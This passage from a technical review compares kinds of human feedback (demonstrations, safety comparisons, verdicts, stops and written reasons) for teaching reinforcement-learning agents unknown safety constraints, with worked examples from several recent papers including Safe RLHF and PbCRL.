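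CoCoRL uses the fact that a mixture of safe policies is also safe on average. Suppose one safe driver averages 6 seconds per trip outside the lane and never speeds, while another averages 6 seconds speeding and never leaves the lane. A car that copied each driver on half its trips would average 3 seconds outside the lane and 3 seconds speeding. Its average cost would be halfway between theirs, so it would be within every limit. Any other policy with the same averages has the same cost and is therefore safe too.

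The agent can trust every policy whose averages lie in the triangle formed by the three drivers' averages. It can't trust a policy that averages 4 seconds of each, although both numbers are below 6. In general, the trusted set is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Lindner, Chen and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull is safe, and that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. They convert the hull into linear constraints, so the agent can reuse it with a new reward.

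Without the reward, the agent can't infer any "no" verdicts from demonstrations. It learns only what is safe, so it needs varied demonstrations to avoid being too cautious. If the demonstrators are optimal for varied linear rewards, the agent eventually finds the best safe policy, but the number of demonstrations the guarantee requires can grow exponentially with the number of features.

It also needs many runs from each demonstrator, because one trip is a poor estimate of a driver's average cost. With six features, three constraints, 20 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.95, the paper's formula gives about 425 runs per demonstrator as enough to keep violations below 1 with 95% probability. A total cost can be as high as 20 in this setting. A few "no" verdicts could make many of these runs unnecessary by showing where the safe set ends.

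### Demonstrations without unsafe data

To learn where the unsafe region is, many methods compare demonstrations with other trajectories, which the agent either collects by exploring or takes from recordings of policies that may have broken the constraint. In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, proposed a way to imagine the unsafe trajectories instead. Their method, CF-KKT, still assumes a known reward in its main form, but not known dynamics:

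1. The agent fits a model of the dynamics to the expert's own runs.
2. It takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly, and predicts where they would have led.
3. It adds up the predicted reward, including an estimate of what would follow the stretch, and does the same for the expert's original actions.
4. If the changed actions come out ahead, it trains a neural network to treat that stretch as infeasible.

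The agent also applies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for a constrained optimum. Roughly, if the dynamics allowed a small change to the expert's actions that would have raised the reward, the constraint must have ruled out that change.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and the model's predictions are exact, an imagined stretch of trajectory that earns more reward than the expert's must break the constraint at least once. Neither condition will hold exactly in practice, and the model is least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the imagined trajectories go.

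CF-KKT nevertheless did well in simulation. In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method. On five robot tasks, CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. For example, a four-legged robot called BlockedAnt broke the constraint on 15 steps out of 1,000 instead of 82, and earned slightly more reward. CF-KKT used only the 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also received 200,000 recorded steps from policies that weren't guaranteed to be safe.

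When the researchers told the agent the form of the constraint and left only one number unknown, a single demonstration was often enough to estimate that number. For a running robot that had to stay above a position of −3, the estimate was −2.98. For BlockedAnt, which had the same limit, the estimate was −2.05, almost a full unit too cautious. The BlockedAnt expert's demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well.

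Outside a simulator, demonstrations have an advantage over verdicts because the agent can learn from them without trying anything that might be unsafe. But the expert must be able to perform the task well. A passenger can judge a ride without being able to drive, and few people could demonstrate how a four-legged robot should move its joints.

Demonstrations can also make an agent too cautious. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) criticises methods that multiply the estimated safety of all the steps in a trajectory, because one step unlike anything the expert did can make the whole trajectory look unsafe. The agent then doesn't learn how to get back to safety. The paper's method assesses each step separately and limits the value of unfamiliar steps by comparing them with the nearest demonstrated step.

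### Comparisons rank trajectories but don't find the threshold

Asking "Which of these was less safe?" requires no skill at the task. The usual statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the answer depends on the difference between the two total costs, C(ξ₁) and C(ξ₂):

P(ξ₁ judged safer) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(ξ₁) − C(ξ₂)))

Adding 5 to the costs of both trajectories doesn't change the probability that an expert prefers one to the other, so comparisons can't show where the threshold is. For example, an expert who requires a gap of at least 1.3 m would accept gaps of 1.4 m and 1.6 m, while one who requires 1.7 m would reject both. Yet both experts would say the 1.6 m gap is safer, and they would agree on every other pair of gaps too.

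Verdicts locate the safety threshold because each one compares a trajectory with it directly. They also complement comparisons between trajectories. If comparisons have ranked seven trajectories from safest to most dangerous, three error-free verdicts are enough to find where the acceptable ones end.

Comparisons are better than verdicts at distinguishing trajectories far from the boundary. For the earlier two segments, with log-odds of approval of 10 and 9.5, the expert says yes to both almost every time. In a direct comparison under the same model, the expert picks the better one 62% of the time. An agent with a known reward and a limit on each trajectory rarely needs this information, but an agent with a limit on average cost does.

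### When comparisons underestimate the danger

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (ICML 2026) argues that the Bradley–Terry model is a poor fit for this second case. In many tasks, one accident leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to stay in a dangerous position, so a few trajectories have very large total costs, and the distribution of costs is heavy-tailed. The Bradley–Terry model learns the order of trajectories well but tends to produce a symmetric distribution, which leaves out the extreme costs.

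For example, suppose nine trajectories each have a cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of 200, with a limit of 25 on the average. The true average is 29, so the policy is infeasible. If the agent estimates the tenth trajectory's cost as 30, it calculates an average of 12 and classifies the policy as safe, even though it has ranked all ten trajectories correctly.

Verdicts wouldn't reveal this mistake either. An expert who rejects every trajectory with a cost above 25 would reject the tenth whether its cost was 30 or 200. The problem arises because the constraint limits the average cost, which yes-or-no answers don't measure. TraCeS avoids it by limiting the share of unacceptable trajectories instead.

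The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, PbCRL, uses comparisons together with a safe-or-unsafe label for each trajectory. An ordinary cost model learns that unsafe trajectories should cost more than zero. PbCRL adds a "dead zone" of width δ, so that the loss for an unsafe trajectory with estimated cost Ĉ becomes

−log σ(Ĉ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function. An unsafe trajectory with an estimated cost of 1 has a loss of 0.31 without the dead zone and 0.69 with δ = 1, so training pushes its cost up further. While the policy is learning, the agent adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share in the labels. Another term in the loss encourages the costs to vary, which gives the policy a clearer signal.

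The table compares four methods on three robot navigation tasks: PbCRL, PPO-Lagrangian, which had the true cost, a standard Bradley–Terry model that also used labels, and RLSF. Each entry gives the average return and then the average cost.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5, 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 24.3, 27.0 | 5.8, 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 4.1, 41.9 | 1.1, 20.1 |
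| Button, 40 | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | 9.0, 50.8 | −2.0, 4.3 |

PbCRL stayed within the limit on all six tasks, three of which involved walking or running, while the Bradley–Terry model exceeded it on five. RLSF was very cautious, probably because it overestimates costs when it learns from segments.

The results support the dead zone better than the theory does. The paper proves that the dead zone gives unsafe trajectories higher costs than they would otherwise have, but not that the resulting average cost is correct. With δ = 2, the agent became too cautious. Matching the share of unsafe trajectories doesn't show that the average is correct either, because in the example above that share is 10% whether the worst trajectory costs 30 or 200. The comparisons were also error-free, so they gave no information about how much more dangerous one trajectory was than another. The Bradley–Terry model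 assumes that people sometimes pick the more dangerous trajectory, and that how often they do so depends on the size of the difference. Some of the underestimation may therefore come from the simulated expert.

### Comparing for reward and judging for safety

If the reward is also unknown, the agent can learn the reward and the safety constraint from different kinds of feedback. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) uses recorded segments that people have compared in pairs for how well they do the task and labelled individually as safe or unsafe. It doesn't use comparisons of safety, because these are often scarce and costly to collect.

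Their method, PreSa, learns neither a reward nor a cost. It starts from a reference policy that imitates all the recorded behaviour, and gives each segment σ a score:

ψ(σ) = Σₜ γᵗ β log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) )

The score is high if the new policy π is more likely than the reference policy to take the actions in the segment, and β sets the scale. In PreSa, the policy "classifies" a segment as safe if its score is above average, and the logistic function turns the score's difference from the average into a probability. PreSa then searches for the policy that best fits the task comparisons among those whose average probability of a correct safety label is at least a chosen level, such as 0.95.

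PreSa avoids errors in a separate cost model, but it changes what the constraint means. The constraint limits how badly the policy sorts recorded segments, not how often it will act unsafely. Gong and colleagues prove that the average safety score on the recorded data will be close to the score on new segments from the same source. They take this as assurance that the policy will stay safe in use, but the new policy will produce different segments, which the proof does not cover. PreSa also leaves no learned cost to reuse for another task.

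In simulation, with 10,000 pairs of segments labelled by a script, PreSa kept the average cost within the limit on 14 of the 17 tasks the paper reports in detail. A version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks did so on at most five, though it usually earned more reward. An agent that imitated whole trajectories known to be safe did better than PreSa on the SafetyGym robot tasks, with a higher average reward (0.27 versus 0.22) and a lower average cost.

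A small study with people tested whether asking about the task and safety separately helps. In two simulated driving tasks, people judged 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on comparisons of overall quality and 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF. The study used ten runs from each of three trained policies per task, so the gap between 85% and 77% could easily be due to chance.

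An agent that already knows its reward could use PreSa without asking for comparisons, because it can compute which of two segments earns more reward. The expert would only have to supply the safety labels.

### Safe RLHF's cost model

Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains its cost model on both comparisons and safety labels, so the model learns to rank responses by harm and also learns the threshold between safe and unsafe. People compare the responses separately for helpfulness and harm. The reward is also unknown, and a separate model learns it from the helpfulness comparisons, so errors in either model affect the result.

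If C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response and C₂ the cost of the other, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two are the logistic loss for yes-or-no verdicts, with the threshold at zero.

Suppose the more harmful response has a cost of 2 and a harmful label, and the other has a cost of −1 and a harmless label. The comparison term is 0.05, and the label terms are 0.13 for the harmful response and 0.31 for the harmless one. If we add 3 to both costs, the comparison term is still 0.05, but the term for the harmless response rises to 2.13 because its cost is now positive despite its harmless label. The labels therefore help determine the threshold between harmful and harmless, while the comparison depends only on the difference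 between the costs.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same cost model as Safe RLHF and defines a response as safe exactly when its cost is zero or less. Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) presents a data set with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. It reports that models trained on both kinds of judgement did better on both measures than models trained on a single set of comparisons.

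Learning from feedback is also easier for a language model's responses than for driving. Gong and colleagues point out that fine-tuning usually treats each response as one isolated decision, whereas errors in a robot's learned reward and cost can build up over many steps.

Work since 2025 has tried to improve the guarantees and the cost estimates. Chittepu and colleagues developed the final safety test described in the previous section because Safe RLHF lacks formal guarantees that the trained model meets the constraint. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) do without a cost model. They first train a language model for reward alone, then use it to train another that balances reward and cost. They prove that this method has the same optimal solutions as using separate reward and cost models, and bound how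 much errors in learning from the comparisons can reduce the reward or cause violations.

Wei and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It limits how often people would judge an output more harmful than an alternative. This standard is relative, so an output can meet it and still be unacceptable if the alternatives are bad enough.

PbCRL's dead zone gave a modest improvement in a preliminary test on a small language model with Safe RLHF's data. An AI judge preferred PbCRL's answers for harmlessness in 82.1% of cases, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and helpfulness scores were nearly equal.

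### Stopping the run at the violation

An expert watching a run can stop it when it becomes unacceptable. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) studied this kind of feedback in *Learning constraints from human stop-feedback in reinforcement learning*, which Chirra and colleagues cite among earlier work on the problem.

An expert who stops a trajectory at step 312 is in effect answering yes for every opening part that ends by step 311 and no for every longer one. In a run of 1,000 steps, a stop can carry up to about 10 bits of information, compared with one bit for a single yes or no. The agent still has to work out which earlier steps led to the violation.

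When an expert gives feedback by stopping the car, the agent relies on the timing of the stop. If the simulation runs at 20 steps per second and the expert takes half a second to react, the stop comes 10 steps late. A nervous expert may also stop the car before anything goes wrong. Catch trials could measure the usual delay. The agent also can't treat an uninterrupted run as a yes unless the expert was paying attention throughout.

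*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people can give this feedback as a side effect of normal supervision. It therefore takes little extra work where somebody, such as a safety driver, is already watching, but a lot where a person would have to watch thousands of runs in real time.

The survey classes emergency stops as a supplement that isn't enough to learn a reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down the weights of a reward more than stops do. In that analysis, a stop compares only the opening of a run with the whole run, whereas a comparison can involve any two runs. Neither conclusion applies directly to an unknown constraint. If the agent already knows the reward, a stop provides the missing information about the threshold, which comparisons can't provide.

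### Written feedback that names the broken requirement

A passenger who writes "too close to the cyclist" reveals which requirement the car broke. This matters most when there are several requirements, because a plain no doesn't show which one the car broke.

In October 2026, Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, analysed how much such explanations help. The agent has a list of H possible requirements, of which K are real. Their algorithm, TRACE (unrelated to TraCeS), adds requirements one at a time:

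1. The agent picks a possible requirement, preferably one that earlier feedback has named.
2. It produces several outputs that satisfy this requirement and all those it has already accepted.
3. If any of the replies contradicts these requirements, it rejects the new one. Otherwise, it accepts it and continues.

For example, an agent that recommends films might test the requirement "from the 1980s". The reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts that requirement and gives a better one. The reply "I wanted a comedy" doesn't contradict it, but shows that another requirement is missing.

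Li and colleagues compare an agent that can use the names of missing requirements given in feedback with one that can only detect contradictions. The number of requirements an agent may have to test grows in proportion to H, the number of candidates, when it can't use the names. When it can, the number grows with K/p, where K is the number of real requirements and p is the probability that informative feedback names a missing one. With 1,000 candidates, three real requirements and p = 0.5, H is 1,000 and K/p is 6.

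The actual guarantees are much closer, because the formulas contain other factors. For a 95% chance of success, they allow about 950 tests with names and 4,800 without. With only 60 candidates, the limit without names falls to about 290 tests, which is lower than the limit with names. But in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, names helped even with short lists. With nine candidates, the agent tested an average of 3.9 requirements with names and 9.1 without. With 60 candidates, it tested 18 with names and 51 without, and its success rate was 99% with names and 74% without.

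The agent needs more than a yes or no to detect a contradiction. If the expert rejects a comedy from the 1980s, the agent can't tell whether the decade was wrong or something else was. With only error-free yes-or-no verdicts, it would have to test a requirement by breaking it. For example, a yes to a film from the 1990s would show that "from the 1980s" isn't required. Such a test is harmless when choosing films but can be dangerous when overtaking cyclists.

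The agent can also misread what people write. When half of the named requirements in the film task were replaced with wrong ones, TRACE still succeeded 60% of the time because it tests a requirement before accepting it. An agent that accepted names immediately succeeded 8% of the time. TRACE depends more on detecting contradictions correctly. In a version that didn't use names, replacing the rule-based detector with a language model cut the share of runs that found an acceptable recommendation from 57% to 21%.

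All these tests involved games, recommendations, poems and travel plans, so we don't know how well the method would work for driving. The method also works only if the agent's list includes the real requirements. The comment "too close" identifies the right feature but not the 1.5 m threshold, so a car would need verdicts as well, or a much longer list with an entry for each distance.

### The inputs side by side

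| Input | What it reveals about the constraint | Main assumption | Work for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a trajectory | which side of the threshold it is on | errors follow a known pattern | watch one clip and answer yes or no |
| Demonstration, known reward | one safe trajectory, and higher-reward ones that must be unsafe | the expert is nearly optimal | perform the task well |
| Demonstrations, unknown reward | a set of policies that are safe on average | all demonstrators obey the constraint | perform the task many times, with varied aims |
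| Comparison of safety | which trajectory costs less, but not the threshold | answers depend on the difference in cost | watch two clips and pick one |
| Comparison plus verdicts | the order of trajectories and the threshold | both kinds of answer reflect the same cost | watch two clips and give three answers |
| Stop | when the run became unacceptable | the expert is attentive and prompt | watch the whole run live |
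| Written reason | which requirement the agent broke | the requirement is on the agent's list, and the agent reads the reason correctly | watch one clip and write a sentence |
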